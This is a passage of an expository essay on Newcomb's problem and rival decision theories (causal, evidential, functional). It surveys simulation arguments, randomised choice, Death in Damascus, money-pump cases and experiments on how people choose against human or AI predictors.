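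Demski calls this a big challenge. He replies that anyone who thinks minds are computations already needs facts about which computations are taking place, and that CDT also takes the causal structure of a problem as given. The second reply is weaker, because people have well-tested ways of finding out what causes what. FDT has no comparable method yet, so its advice is clear when the predictor uses an exact copy of the chooser or only a statistic about birthplace, but uncertain in many cases in between.

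### A predictor that runs a simulation

If the predictor's model of the chooser is detailed enough to be conscious, one argument for taking only one box requires no new decision theory. Aaronson (2005), in *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, argues that a chooser could base her decision on anything in her mind, such as whether the words in a childhood memory have an odd number of letters. A predictor that could always foresee her choice would therefore have to reproduce all of her thoughts, and she could not tell whether she was the real chooser or the predictor's copy.

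Let s be her credence that she is the simulation, and suppose that in either case she wants the real person to win as much as possible. Taking one box instead of both then has these effects:

| | Effect on the real person's winnings |
|---|---|
| **She is the real chooser** | Loses K |
| **She is the simulation** | Gains M, because the predictor fills the box |

Both are causal effects, because the simulation makes its choice before the predictor fills the box. CDT recommends one box when:

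s · M − (1 − s) · K > 0

which simplifies to s > K/(M + K). With the usual sums, the threshold is 1,000/1,001,000, or just under one in a thousand. Neal sets s at one half, which puts one-boxing ahead by $499,500.

EDT also recommends taking one box here, by $999,000 · R. For a nearly perfect predictor, this is about twice CDT's figure, because EDT also counts what her choice indicates about the other version of her. Neal concludes that the strong appeal of one-boxing against a nearly perfect predictor is not evidence for EDT. He thinks only a simulation could be so accurate, and CDT also recommends one-boxing when the predictor uses a simulation.

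The argument also works with transparent boxes. To find out what the chooser would do on seeing a million, the predictor must show its simulation a million. So a chooser who sees the million may still be the simulation, and CDT can recommend leaving the $1,000.

### What the simulation argument assumes

Neal assumes functionalism, the view that a system with the right organisation is conscious whatever it is made of. Otherwise the simulation might have no experiences, and a chooser who knew she had experiences would know she was real. Neal would then treat the simulation like any other source of statistical evidence and take both boxes. The argument also assumes that such a simulation is possible. Quantum physics rules out a perfect copy of a person's physical state, and nobody knows whether a rougher copy would reproduce her choices reliably. A commenter on Aaronson's post adds that the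 predictor needs to foresee only one choice, which might not require simulating her whole mind.

But the threshold is so low that she doesn't need to be convinced of any of this. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that functionalism is true and a 10% chance that the predictor uses a detailed simulation. If both are true, she thinks she is equally likely to be the real or the simulated version. If she treats the two possibilities as independent, s is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.005, which is five times the threshold.

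The simulation must also care about the real chooser's money, since it will probably cease to exist soon after choosing. A chooser who cared only about her own experiences would act as though she were real, and CDT would recommend taking both boxes. Neal doubts that such indifference to the real chooser is coherent, because a person changes from minute to minute, and someone indifferent to people very like herself would have to be indifferent to her own future. This does not seem to follow, because she could care about her future self for continuing her life, and the real chooser will not continue the simulation's life. A commenter on MacAskill's essay thinks people plausibly do have selfish values of this kind.

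She does not have to value the real person's money as much as her own, however. If she values each dollar the real person receives at a fraction g of a dollar to herself when she is the simulation, CDT recommends taking one box when s · g · M is greater than (1 − s) · K. With s at one half, g only has to exceed one in a thousand.

### Several unreliable simulations

A predictor whose simulations are imperfect might run several and follow the majority. Neal works out a case with three. Each simulation and the real chooser independently take one box with probability p, using some random process, and none of them knows which one she is. The probability that at least two of the three simulations take one box, so that the predictor fills the opaque box, is:

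q = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

The real person's expected payoff is q · M + (1 − p) · K. It is highest when:

p · (1 − p) = K/(6M)

With the usual sums, the best p is about 0.99983, and the expected payoff is $1,000,000.08, only eight cents more than from always taking one box. The gain grows as the prizes become more equal. If M is $10,000, the best p is about 0.983, and the expected payoff is about $10,008.43.

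Randomising helps because a single simulation that takes both boxes can't change the majority. The chooser can therefore give herself a small chance of taking both, which occasionally gets the real person the extra $1,000. She would prefer to take both boxes only when she is real, but she can't tell whether she is.

The same p makes sense from her own point of view. She has a one in four chance of being the real chooser, in which case one-boxing loses K. She has a three in four chance of being a simulation, and her choice then matters only if the other two simulations disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). If she expects every version of her to randomise with the same p, one-boxing leads under both EDT and CDT by:

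(3/4) · 2p(1 − p) · M − (1/4) · K

At the best p this is zero, so she has no reason to regret either result of the random process. If she were certain that the others would all take one box, her vote could not matter, and taking both would be worth $250 more. Neal uses this to reject the idea that the real and simulated choosers must be treated as one person who always makes the same choice.

The lead is also zero at a second value of p, about 0.00017. Below that, the simulations are so unlikely to disagree that taking both boxes is better again. A follower of CDT who is nearly certain that every version of her will take both boxes therefore has good reason to do so herself, and the real person gets about $1,000. A follower of FDT avoids this outcome because she chooses p for all four versions at once, and the p with the highest expected payoff is 0.99983.

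## Tossing a coin, and choices that change one's own beliefs

Taking both boxes with a small probability gains a few cents against a predictor that follows the majority of several unreliable simulations. Tossing a coin can gain nearly $500 or lose nearly $1 million against other predictors, depending on how they treat people they expect to randomise.

### Three rules for people who randomise

Suppose the chooser uses a coin or dice to take one box with probability p and both boxes otherwise. She settles on p before the examination. The predictor correctly identifies p but can't foresee the result of the toss or roll.

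| What the predictor does | Expected payoff if she randomises | Payoff at p = 0.51 |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the box empty for anyone who randomises | (1 − p) · K | $490 |
| Fills the box with probability p | p · M + (1 − p) · K | $510,490 |
| Fills the box if one-boxing is the likelier act | M + (1 − p) · K, for p above 1/2 | $1,000,490 |

In a note to his 1969 paper, Nozick adopted the rule in the top row. Neal finds it unmotivated and compares it to a rule that empties the box for anyone who uses logarithms while deliberating. But a predictor could follow the rule, and a chooser who knew that it did would have good reason not to randomise.

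Aaronson uses the middle rule in *Dude, it’s like you read my mind*. The box is full with probability p, independently of how the coin lands, so her expected payoff is:

p² · M + p(1 − p) · (M + K) + (1 − p)² · K = p · M + (1 − p) · K

Each extra percentage point of one-boxing adds $9,990, so she does best with p = 1. Neal notes that this rule preserves the original dispute, since EDT recommends p = 1 and CDT recommends p = 0. The rule also makes the predictor less accurate. If p is one half, the predictor is right only half the time.

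The blog post *How to formalize predictors* contrasts this predictor with a stronger one that foresees how the coin will land. Her average payoff is the same against both, because in both cases the box is full with probability p and she takes the $1,000 with probability 1 − p. But against the stronger predictor she never leaves with nothing or with $1,001,000.

A coin earns more than certain one-boxing only under the bottom rule. At p = 0.51 the box is sure to be full, and 49% of the time she also takes the $1,000. Lowering p toward one half brings the average closer to $1,000,500 without reaching it, so no p is best. The same post mentions a predictor that fills the box unless she is certain to take both. She could then take both with probability 0.99 or 0.999, but a higher probability below 1 would always earn more.

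The $490 gain depends on the predictor telling a 51–49 split from a 49–51 split. One mistake costs her a million dollars, more than she would gain in 2,000 successful rounds. Randomising is worthwhile only if it raises her risk of an empty box by less than 0.049 percentage points. Suppose the predictor's estimates of p are normally distributed around the true value with a standard deviation of five percentage points. At p = 0.51, it would leave the box empty about 42% of the time, and she would average about $580,000. Her best p would be about 0.71, which gains only $277 over certain one-boxing.

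She must also obey the coin. Under CDT, she should not do so once the predictor has acted, since each percentage point of one-boxing costs her $10 on average, whatever the box holds. Under EDT, too, she can have reason to ignore the coin. Neal imagines that half of all choosers one-box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2, and that the predictor can tell the two groups apart perfectly. It is then right 80% of the time. But a chooser who has settled on 0.8 can work out that her box is full. If the coin then comes up for one box, she should take both under either theory, as long as the predictor relied only on the probability she had settled on. She therefore needs a way to bind herself to the coin's result.

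### Death in Damascus

Tossing a coin is more tempting when each option looks worse as soon as one leans towards it. Gibbard and Harper gave the best-known example, *Death in Damascus*, in 1978. A man who meets Death in Damascus flees to Aleppo, where Death had expected to find him. Slezak used another version of this story against pretenders.

Gibbard and Harper add that Death works from an appointment book based on highly reliable predictions made weeks in advance. The man dies if and only if the book lists the city he is in. He knows all this, so whether he goes to Aleppo or stays in Damascus, his choice would be strong evidence that the book lists that city.

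To see how his beliefs move, let r be the accuracy of the book, whichever city he chooses. Surviving is worth 1 to him and dying 0, and the journey costs c. Let q be his credence that he will travel. His credence that the book says Aleppo is then:

a = r · q + (1 − r) · (1 − q)

He survives in Damascus if the book says Aleppo, and in Aleppo if it says Damascus. Under CDT:

U(staying) = a

U(travelling) = 1 − a − c

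With r at 0.9 and c at 0.1, these values are:

| Credence that he will travel | Credence that the book says Aleppo | Value of staying | Value of travelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 0.4375 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |

If he is sure that he will stay, he should travel, and if he is sure that he will travel, he should stay. This is decision instability. The two acts are equally good only when a is (1 − c)/2. Substituting the formula for a and solving for q gives the resting point:

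q = 1/2 − c/(2(2r − 1))

This credence falls as the journey's cost c rises, and it reaches zero when c equals 2r − 1, which is 0.8 for a book that is right 90% of the time. Above that cost, staying is better even for someone certain that he will stay, so the instability disappears.

EDT has no such difficulty. The man has a 10% chance of surviving in either city, so he should save himself the journey.

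In Newcomb's problem, leaning towards an option also changes the chooser's beliefs. As she leans towards taking both boxes, she thinks the opaque box is more likely to be empty. But under CDT this lowers the value of both acts equally, and because two-boxing dominates, it stays $1,000 ahead whatever she comes to believe. Neither of the man's options dominates, so a change in his beliefs can reverse their ranking.

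### Looking for a choice that lasts

Richard Jeffrey proposed that people should choose only ratifiable acts. An act is ratifiable if it would still be best given what the chooser would believe after definitely deciding on it. In Newcomb's problem, only two-boxing passes this test. In Damascus, neither act passes if the journey reduces the value of the man's outcome by less than 0.8, so he cannot use the test to choose in exactly the cases where he needs help.

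Brian Skyrms instead models deliberation as a process. *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger 2023) gives the main rule, that a person's credence that she will perform an act rises while that act has the higher expected value. If the man follows CDT and starts with a credence of 0.2 that he will travel, travelling is worth 0.64 and staying 0.26, so his credence rises. If he starts at 0.8, travelling is worth 0.16 and staying 0.74, so it falls. Either way, his credence ends up at 0.4375.

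Skyrms also used this kind of model to test a version of the tickle defence. Jeffrey and Eells thought that someone who deliberates fully learns her own final beliefs and desires. Her choice would then give her no further evidence about the box, and EDT would recommend two-boxing. Skyrms therefore assumed that the deliberator's choice becomes weaker evidence as she becomes surer of what she will do.

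Suppose, for illustration, that x is her credence that she will take both boxes, and that one-boxing raises her credence in a full box by 3.2 · x · (1 − x) compared with two-boxing. This gap is 0.8 when she is completely undecided, the same as for a predictor that is right 90% of the time, and zero when she is certain what she will do. EDT favours taking one box while the gap is above 0.001. Unless she starts out almost certain that she will take both, she therefore becomes more confident that she will take one. Her deliberation stops when she is about 99.97% sure of this, because EDT then rates the two acts as equally good.

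Huttegger objects that she has no reason to stop thinking at that point, because her choice still carries some evidence about the box and she could still learn something by reflecting further. In his model, the gap keeps shrinking even when the acts are equally good, and she always ends up deciding to take both boxes. This seems right if reflection can reveal everything that connects her choice with the prediction. But if the predictor relied on a gene variant she couldn't detect, reflection might never reveal it. Huttegger himself says that EDT and CDT cannot always be reconciled in this way.

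Even if the man in Damascus reaches his resting point, he still has to be in one city or the other. Frank Arntzenius treats the resting point as a "mixed" decision, which here would be to travel with probability 0.4375. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, argues that in many such cases this proposal depends on calculating expected utilities incorrectly. It is also unclear how the man could carry out a mixed decision if he has no way to randomise, or if Death punishes people who do.

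Plommer tentatively prefers a proposal by the philosopher James Joyce, who thinks people should decide only after considering all the information deliberation can give them. When the man's deliberation comes to rest, both acts have the same expected value, so he may pick either. Huttegger notes that real people have limited time to deliberate, but accepts Joyce's requirement as an ideal.

A more serious worry is that this view permits the man to travel even when he must sacrifice a lot to do so. Suppose the journey subtracts 0.7 from the value of travelling. The resting point is then a credence of 0.0625 that he will travel, and both acts are worth 0.15. He may therefore give up 70% of the value of his life to reach a city where, once he has chosen it, he gives himself a 10% chance of surviving, though he could have had the same chance at home without giving up anything. Joyce can answer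 that the man's choice of city is only evidence about the book and does not change it, but this is harder to accept here than in Newcomb's problem, where following the causal advice at least guarantees an extra $1,000.

### Boxes that a causal theorist buys at a loss

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, turn this instability into a way of making money. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday she put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy. Both of them think that her prediction is 75% likely to be right. Any box he buys therefore has a 25% chance of holding $3, so he loses 25 cents on average:

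0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25

EDT tells him to buy nothing, but CDT tells him to buy a box. Let p₁ and p₂ be his credences that the seller expected him to buy box 1 and box 2. A box is full unless she expected him to buy it, so his credences that the boxes are full are 1 − p₁ and 1 − p₂. Since p₁ and p₂ add up to at most 1, he must think at least one box is at least 50% likely to be full. He values that box at $1.50 or more, so he expects to gain at least 50 cents by buying it. As soon as he has paid, he thinks it is probably empty and regrets his choice.

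Oesterheld and Conitzer then add an earlier step that makes the loss certain. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents. The buyer can't commit on Monday to buying nothing on Tuesday. If he follows CDT, he expects to buy a box and lose 25 cents, so he pays the 20 cents, even though he could have lost nothing by refusing both offers. Philosophers call a set of offers that guarantees a loss a Dutch book.

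A causal theorist already accepts that her preferences can change over time in Newcomb's problem, where she would pay to commit to one box before the prediction but not after it. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that her preferences change there because she loses her influence over what is in the box when the predictor examines her, and that nothing similar happens between Monday and Tuesday.

Schwarz's *More troublesome sequential choices* defends a version of CDT that does not recommend buying either box. Schwarz thinks an option should be best according to the buyer's beliefs at the time of choice, not his beliefs before deliberating. None of the three options meets this condition. If the buyer is about to buy one box, the other looks better, and if he is about to buy neither, both look full. The buyer should therefore remain undecided. If the seller can't foresee how this indecision will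 end, the buyer is as likely to buy the full box as the empty one. He then gains 50 cents on average and has no reason to pay on Monday.

On this defence, the seller is not 75% accurate about such a buyer. Schwarz thinks that if she can foresee how his indecision will end, there may be no rational choice, though buying nothing still seems better than buying a box. Someone who expects to foolishly buy a box on Tuesday might then be right to pay on Monday.

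So a lot depends on how predictable undecided people are, though the seller needs very little accuracy. If she is right 51% of the time, she can put $2.02 in the boxes instead of $3. The buyer still values one of them at $1.01 or more, but he loses about a cent on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that most people who try to be unpredictable in rock-paper-scissors fail. They cite an online program that, by October 2020, had won 61% more rounds than it had lost, out of roughly 2.2 million.

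A fair coin would make the buyer unpredictable, but ordinary CDT never requires him to toss one. The seller could also watch for a toss and empty both boxes if she sees one. Tossing would then cause a loss, so CDT would advise against it, and the buyer would be as predictable as before.

Oesterheld and Conitzer call the offer a "devastating counterexample" to orthodox CDT, but they also suggest a way to keep two-boxing. The buyer could consider several sets of probabilities and judge each option by the set that is worst for it. Under the worst set for each box, that box is probably empty, so he buys neither. He would still two-box in Newcomb's problem, because two-boxing is $1,000 better under every set. But this caution might lead him to turn down a good bet if, unknown to him, the seller had filled one of the boxes by tossing a coin.

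Schwarz finds a case from Gallow more puzzling. Someone takes one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next one, with A following C. A reliable predictor has put nothing in the box it expects her to end up with, $100 in the one after it, and a $100 debt in the one before it. Suppose she has taken A. If she is about to keep it, she expects nothing in A and $100 in B. If she is about to swap, she expects the debt in A and nothing in B. Either way B seems $100 better, so CDT tells her to pay the $60. She probably ends up with an empty box, while a follower of EDT keeps her first box and breaks even.

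Staying undecided doesn't help here, because swapping is a stable choice. Schwarz replies that the predictor gives followers of CDT worse boxes, much as in Newcomb's problem. That explains why she is poorer, but it is less comforting than in Newcomb's problem because she pays for the swap herself.

### Newcomb insurance

Ahmed's Newcomb insurance (2014) has the same structure as the compulsory bet described earlier: the chooser picks her boxes, then bets on whether the prediction was right. The opaque box holds $100 if the predictor expected one-boxing and nothing otherwise, and the transparent box is empty. A bet that the prediction was right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. With a predictor that is right 80% of the time, the possible plans pay:

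| Plan | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both | Average, given the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Take one, bet right** | $125 | −$75 | $85 |
| **Take one, bet wrong** | $75 | $75 | $75 |
| **Take both, bet right** | $25 | $25 | $25 |
| **Take both, bet wrong** | $175 | −$25 | $15 |

Once she has chosen her boxes, both theories tell her to bet that the predictor was right, which gains $5 on average. But, as before, each plan that ends with this bet pays $50 less in both columns than a plan that ends with the opposite bet. Ahmed concludes that two-boxers can't criticise one-boxers for passing up something better, since the same criticism applies to followers of CDT.

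A causal theorist can reply that a plan she will not carry out is not a real option. When she chooses her boxes, she knows that she will later bet that the predictor was right, so she should compare only the two plans that end that way. She can add that EDT does no better by this standard, since it recommends taking one box and betting that the predictor was right, which pays $50 less in both columns than taking both boxes and betting that the predictor was wrong. Ahmed accepts this, because he wants only to show that the criticism doesn't favour either theory.

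Neal argues instead that no predictor could create this problem by ordinary means. Suppose a follower of CDT compares whole plans and trusts herself to carry out the one she picks. She rejects both plans that end with betting that the prediction was right, because each is dominated. Taking one box and betting that the prediction was wrong is certain to pay $75. Taking both boxes and making the same bet is better only if she thinks the predictor probably expected her to take one. But as she leans towards taking both, she comes to think it probably expected that, so she switches back to taking one, and the cycle starts again.

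To show how this might end, Neal gives her a display that shows "1" or "2" and a button that switches between them. A bell rings when about ten minutes remain, but she doesn't know exactly when time will run out. Whatever the display shows then becomes her choice. Each time she leans one way, she finds a reason to press the button, so her choice depends on the timing of her last press.

If the transparent box holds b dollars, she comes to rest with a credence in one-boxing of:

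1/2 − b/(200(2R − 1))

This is the formula for the man in Damascus, with b/100 in place of c. In Ahmed's version b is zero, so she thinks one-boxing and two-boxing are equally likely, and that the two predictions are equally likely too. But a predictor that only sorts people into groups can't foresee when she will press the button. Her choice is then independent of the prediction, so the prediction has only an even chance of being right, which contradicts the assumption that it is right 80% of the time. Neal shows that the contradiction remains as long as b is below $50. Above $50, taking both boxes and betting right dominates taking one and betting wrong, so the puzzle disappears.

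Only a detailed simulation could foresee such a choice, and the chooser might then be the simulation herself. Neal finds that, under this assumption, CDT and EDT both recommend taking one box and betting right, which pays nearly $125 on average if the simulation is nearly perfect. The plan is ratifiable, and it is no longer dominated, because her choice may determine what the real person finds in the box. But Neal doubts that any simulation could be that accurate about someone who keeps changing her mind.

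His argument succeeds against the chooser who compares whole plans, but it is less convincing against one who foresees her later bet. If she starts by thinking that the predictor probably expected one box, she takes one; otherwise she takes both. Each choice strengthens the belief that led to it, so she has no reason to keep switching. Neal suspects that further reflection would unsettle such a choice because it rests on a first impression, but he does not pursue the point. If first impressions differ between groups of people, a predictor could use them as it uses any other trait, and this chooser would still face Ahmed's problem.

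## Experiments on people facing a predictor

Nozick and Neal disagreed about how people would choose when facing a mediocre predictor, but neither had tested anyone. Other researchers have tested people on versions of the problem since the 1970s, and the share who take one box has ranged from about a third to nearly nine in ten.

*Scientific American* discussed the problem in 1974, and 483 of the 652 readers who wrote in with their choice (74%) favoured one box. In a 1979 experiment by MacCrimmon and Larsson, 17 of 19 people did. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers*, which reviews these results, points out that the readers had just read an argument for each side, and that the 19 people may have thought their choice could affect the earlier prediction. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, by contrast, about 40% favoured two boxes and 31% favoured one.

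### A program that did not exist

The psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky tried to rule out any such influence in *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992). Neal quotes their instructions. Forty people first answered several dozen questions about prisoner's dilemmas. The experimenters then told them that a program developed at MIT had analysed their answers and predicted their next choice. One box held 20 points, and the other held either 250 or nothing. Of the earlier participants who took only the second box, 92% had supposedly found 250 points in it, compared with 17% of those who took both. The program was therefore right about 92% of one-boxers and 83% of two-boxers, and the evidential values are:

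V(one-boxing) = 0.92 × 250 = 230 points

V(two-boxing) = 20 + 0.17 × 250 = 62.5 points

Twenty-six of the 40 people, or 65%, took one box.

In Shafir and Tversky's prisoner's dilemmas, some people defected when they knew the other player's choice, whether it was to cooperate or to defect, but cooperated when they did not know it. Shafir and Tversky thought this behavior and one-boxing might both come from quasi-magical thinking, in which people act as if they could influence an outcome without actually believing that they can. They did not conclude that the one-boxers were following EDT. But a follower of EDT would also take one box without knowing its contents and both boxes after seeing them, so this pattern is a sign of confusion only if EDT is wrong.

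The prediction program did not exist. Neal guesses that the experimenters always put 250 points in the box, to avoid controversy. He adds that the points were worth only about a dollar, so people may have cared about something other than the money and may not have bothered to question the program's record. The session took about 40 minutes, which left little time to deliberate. Ahmed suspects that participants thought the program detected their initial inclinations. Someone who knew her own inclination would then have no evidential reason to take one box. Neal sees little sign that participants thought the program worked this way.

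Shafir and Tversky later found a simple rule, based on the earlier answers, that would have correctly predicted the choices of 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. With a predictor that accurate, EDT values one box at 175 points and both at 92.5. But they chose the rule using the same 40 people, so it would probably be less accurate for new people.

### An AI as the supposed predictor

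Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University ran four online studies between February 2025 and March 2026, with 1,305 people in all. In the first two, the transparent box held $1 and the opaque box held $3 or nothing. Some participants believed that an AI had predicted their choice. For the others, a random device such as a picker wheel decided what went in the box. The shares who took one box were:

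| | AI | Random device |
|---|---|---|
| **First study (200 people)** | 41% | 26% |
| **Second study, no interaction beforehand** | 45% | 15% |
| **Second study, after interacting with the AI or device** | 42% | 15% |

The interaction with the AI was a short conversation in which a chatbot asked people about an expensive purchase, luck and regret, described their personality, and told them it knew what they would do next. The conversation made no detectable difference.

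Across both studies, the odds of one-boxing were 3.39 times as high with the AI (95% confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70). The ratio was about 2 in the first study and 4.3 in the second, so the combined figure averages two rather different results. Because these ratios compare odds, they are larger than the difference in how likely people were to take one box, which in the second study was about 2.8 times as high with the AI as with the random device.

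A random device is right half the time, so EDT and CDT both recommend taking both boxes against it. Yet between 15% and 26% of people took only one, so whim or confusion probably explains some of the one-boxing against the AI too. The supposed AI raised the one-boxing rate by about 15 percentage points in the first study and 28 in the second.

The researchers calculate that one-boxing against the AI reduced earnings by 10.7% to 42.9%. The lower figure assumes that every opaque box was full, so one-boxers got $3 instead of $4, and the higher figure assumes that every opaque box was empty, so they got nothing instead of $1. Both figures hold the contents fixed, as a causal theorist would. An evidential theorist who knew that the "AI" in the first study predicted one-boxing for everyone would have done the same, but the participants didn't know this.

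### Whether the one-boxers trusted the AI enough

With $1 and $3 in the boxes, the switching point for EDT is much higher than in the usual problem:

R > 1/2 + 1/(2 × 3) = 0.667

In the second study, after choosing but before seeing the result, participants estimated how many times out of 100 the AI would predict the choice they had made. The average estimate was about 62. At that accuracy, the expected value is $1.86 for taking one box and $2.14 for taking both, so taking both is the better choice under EDT.

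The one-boxers may still have followed the evidential rule. The average estimate covers everyone who faced the AI, and fewer than half of them took one box. If the one-boxers had averaged 75 and the two-boxers 52, the overall average would still be about 62, and EDT would recommend to each group the choice it made. Testing whether people followed the rule would require comparing each person's choice with her own estimate.

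Even individual estimates are limited because they cover only the choice a person actually made. Applying EDT also requires the probability that the box would be full if she made the other choice. A one-boxer who thought the AI predicted one-boxing for everyone would answer 100, but under EDT she should take both boxes. People may also have raised their estimates to justify a choice they had already made.

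The researchers fitted several models to the choices. A causal model assumed that people ignored the link between their choice and the prediction, an evidential model assumed that they reasoned as EDT recommends, and a mixed model combined the two. The mixed model fitted best, scoring 713 on a scale where lower is better, compared with 716 for the evidential model and 729 for the causal one. But the causal model was a weak comparison, because it assigned everyone the same probability of one-boxing, whether they faced an AI or a random device. A model based only on which of these people faced, and not on how accurate they thought the predictor was, would score about 670. So the AI seems to have affected people in some way that none of the three models captures.

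People's explanations suggest that their reasoning varied. One person took one box because the AI was probably accurate, which is close to the evidential argument. Another took one box because they expected the AI to predict that they would want the guaranteed dollar. If they were right about the AI, the box they took was empty, and neither theory recommends taking one box on those grounds. Several two-boxers said they wanted to be sure of getting at least $1. Their reason was caution rather than the dominance argument, and it might have led them to refuse the second box if taking it had carried any risk.

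The third study used three everyday stories. In one, a company has decided whether to offer someone a job, based on a prediction of whether she will go to interviews elsewhere. The decision is final, but she has not heard it when a second company invites her to an interview. Declining the invitation corresponds to one-boxing. Each of the 303 participants read one story with an AI predictor, one with a human expert and one with no predictor. The AI made people more willing to give up a sure benefit here too. But one person declined the interview so as not to "jeopardize" the offer, and another, in a story about freelance work, said that the AI would screen them out if they applied for both tasks. These people seem to have thought that their choice could still affect the decision. If it could, CDT would also recommend giving up the sure benefit.

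### Predictions that come true or defeat themselves

In the fourth study, 201 people chose five times and saw the result after each round. For half of them the AI always predicted one-boxing, and for the other half it always predicted two-boxing. The researchers' statistical model gives these estimates for a typical participant:

| | Takes one box in round 1 | Takes one box in round 5 | Prediction right in round 5 |
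|---|---|---|---|
| **AI always predicts one-boxing** | 47% | 49% | 49% |
| **AI always predicts two-boxing** | 51% | 24% | 76% |

The AI that always predicted two-boxing became more accurate although its predictions never changed. People who took one box found it empty, and many then switched to taking both, which made the next prediction correct. The other group showed no similar change. A one-boxer who found $3 could easily feel that she had chosen well, although taking both would have given her $4.

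In the last round, the AI was right about every two-boxer and wrong about every one-boxer, for an overall accuracy of 76%. This is how the constant predictor that Levi worried about would perform, so the AI's record was no reason, under EDT, to take one box. Participants' estimates of its accuracy rose only slightly, from about 56% to 60%. They seem to have learned that the box was usually empty rather than that the AI was skilled. Even so, they took one box more often in the last round than people facing a random device had in the second study.

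A prediction can have the opposite effect if people see it before they choose. Gorny, Groos and Strobel (2024), in *Do Personalized AI Predictions Change Subsequent Decision-Outcomes?*, studied the dictator game, in which one person decides how much money to share with another. They trained an AI on about 15,700 earlier decisions to predict whether someone would give at most a quarter of the money, between a quarter and a half, or more than half. People who saw their prediction gave less than people who received none, although most of the change was within the predicted range. People who strongly dislike threats to their freedom were more likely to give less than the AI had predicted.

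Gorny and colleagues call a prediction that people deliberately falsify a "self-defying prophecy". Resentment of being predicted may not be the whole explanation, because giving fell most among people from whom another person had chosen to withhold the prediction. In Newcomb's problem, the chooser can't deliberately do the opposite of the prediction, because she doesn't know what it is.

### Predicting the choice from mouse movements

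None of these experiments used a predictor with proven skill. Tabatabaeian, Pilkington and Dale (2015) came closer in *Real-world implementation of Newcomb's thought experiment, using mouse-tracking techniques*. They recorded how people moved a mouse while reading about the task and choosing, and correctly predicted 73% of the choices before people made them. They think the movements revealed indecision between the two options.

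If the method were right about 73% of one-boxers and 73% of two-boxers, EDT would recommend taking one box with the usual sums, and even with $1 and $3. But 73% is the overall success rate, and the rates for the two groups may be very different.

A mouse-based predictor would also have to fill the box before the chooser had time to think. The tickle defence would apply if she noticed the same early leaning in herself.

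### Welcome news and good choices

A causal theorist who takes both boxes can still hope to learn that she took only one, since this would probably mean she is a millionaire. The philosopher James Joyce and other defenders of CDT use this distinction between welcome news and good choices to explain why people feel torn. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reports two surveys that tested whether ordinary two-boxers draw this distinction.

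Participants imagined a game show where they could take or refuse $1,000. A machine had already put $1 million in their bank account if it predicted they would refuse. In the second survey's version, the machine had never been wrong in 2 million predictions. After choosing, participants imagined waking up the next morning, unable to remember their choice, and said which choice they would prefer to learn they had made.

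| | First survey | Second survey |
|---|---|---|
| **People left after exclusions** | 99 of 343 | 92 of 320 |
| **Refused the $1,000 (one-boxing)** | 84 (84.8%) | 31 (33.7%) |
| **Took it (two-boxing)** | 15 (15.2%) | 61 (66.3%) |
| **Two-boxers who preferred to learn they had refused** | 6 of 15 | 5 of 61 |

Only 11 of the 76 two-boxers gave the answer that a causal theorist who trusted the machine would give. The paper concludes that two-boxers outside philosophy generally do not separate the two kinds of preference. Alternatively, many of them may not have believed that the machine could predict their own choice. Someone who thinks her choice is no evidence about what is in her bank account would simply be glad to learn that she took the $1,000. People may also have wanted their second answer to match their first.

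The surveys also included questions about whether people would rather have a pain or pleasure in their past or their future, to test whether two-boxers care less about the past in general. One-boxers and two-boxers gave similar answers, so a general tendency to discount the past does not seem to explain two-boxing.

One-boxing fell from 85% in the first survey to 34% in the second. The second survey added a sentence explaining that the machine used information it had collected before the show. It also asked four comprehension questions instead of two, so people had to consider what they would get if the machine was wrong. The paper attributes the fall mainly to the extra questions, because Shafir and Tversky had included a similar explanation and most of their participants still took one box. The paper suggests that people tend to treat a very strong correlation as if it were causal, but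 do so less once they have thought about the exceptions.

This is plausible, but the two surveys also recruited people from different websites, and each excluded more than two thirds of its participants, mostly for failing checks or misunderstanding the stories. The people who remained after the harder questions may have differed from those in the other survey. A better test would randomly give people from the same website either two questions or four, and count everyone's choices.

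### Acting to produce a good sign

In *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies* (1984), George Quattrone and Amos Tversky studied the same kind of reasoning without boxes or predictors. Thirty-eight students held a forearm in very cold water for as long as they could bear, then exercised and did it again. Before the second attempt, the experimenters told some students that people with healthier hearts could tolerate the cold for longer after exercise, and told others the opposite. Most students' tolerance changed in the direction they believed was a sign of good health, although they had no reason to think that how long they kept an arm in the water would affect their heart.

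This resembles the smoking lesion, with the type of heart in place of the lesion. Under CDT, enduring extra pain just to get a sign of a healthy heart is pointless. EDT would recommend it only if holding on still indicated a healthy heart when someone did it deliberately. If a person knows that she is holding on to get a good result, that motive explains her tolerance, so her tolerance is no longer much evidence about her heart.

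Most of the students denied trying to change their tolerance. According to the Stanford University News Service, the few who admitted it were less confident in the diagnosis. Tversky thought the others had to hide the effort from themselves to conclude they were healthy. If so, they were not following EDT, which tells people to use all their evidence, including what they know about their own motives.

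Later experiments support this reading. *Effort denial in self-deception* describes women who changed their pain tolerance when it supposedly indicated how good their skin would be in future, and who denied making an effort to do so. In *Self-deception requires vagueness* (2010), participants tracked a dot on a screen after hearing that speed was a sign of high or low intelligence. They changed their speed to appear more intelligent only when the feedback on their performance was vague, presumably because precise figures made it harder to overlook what they were doing.

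Quattrone and Tversky also gave each of 315 students one of two theories about what decides elections. More students said they would vote if the theory let them think of their own vote as a sign that like-minded people would vote too, even though their vote had the same causal effect under both theories. This experiment is closer to Neal's impersonal problem, where a typical person's choice is evidence of what the majority will do. It is also better evidence that people reason evidentially than the cold-water study, because the students did not need to hide anything from themselves.

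### What people's choices can establish

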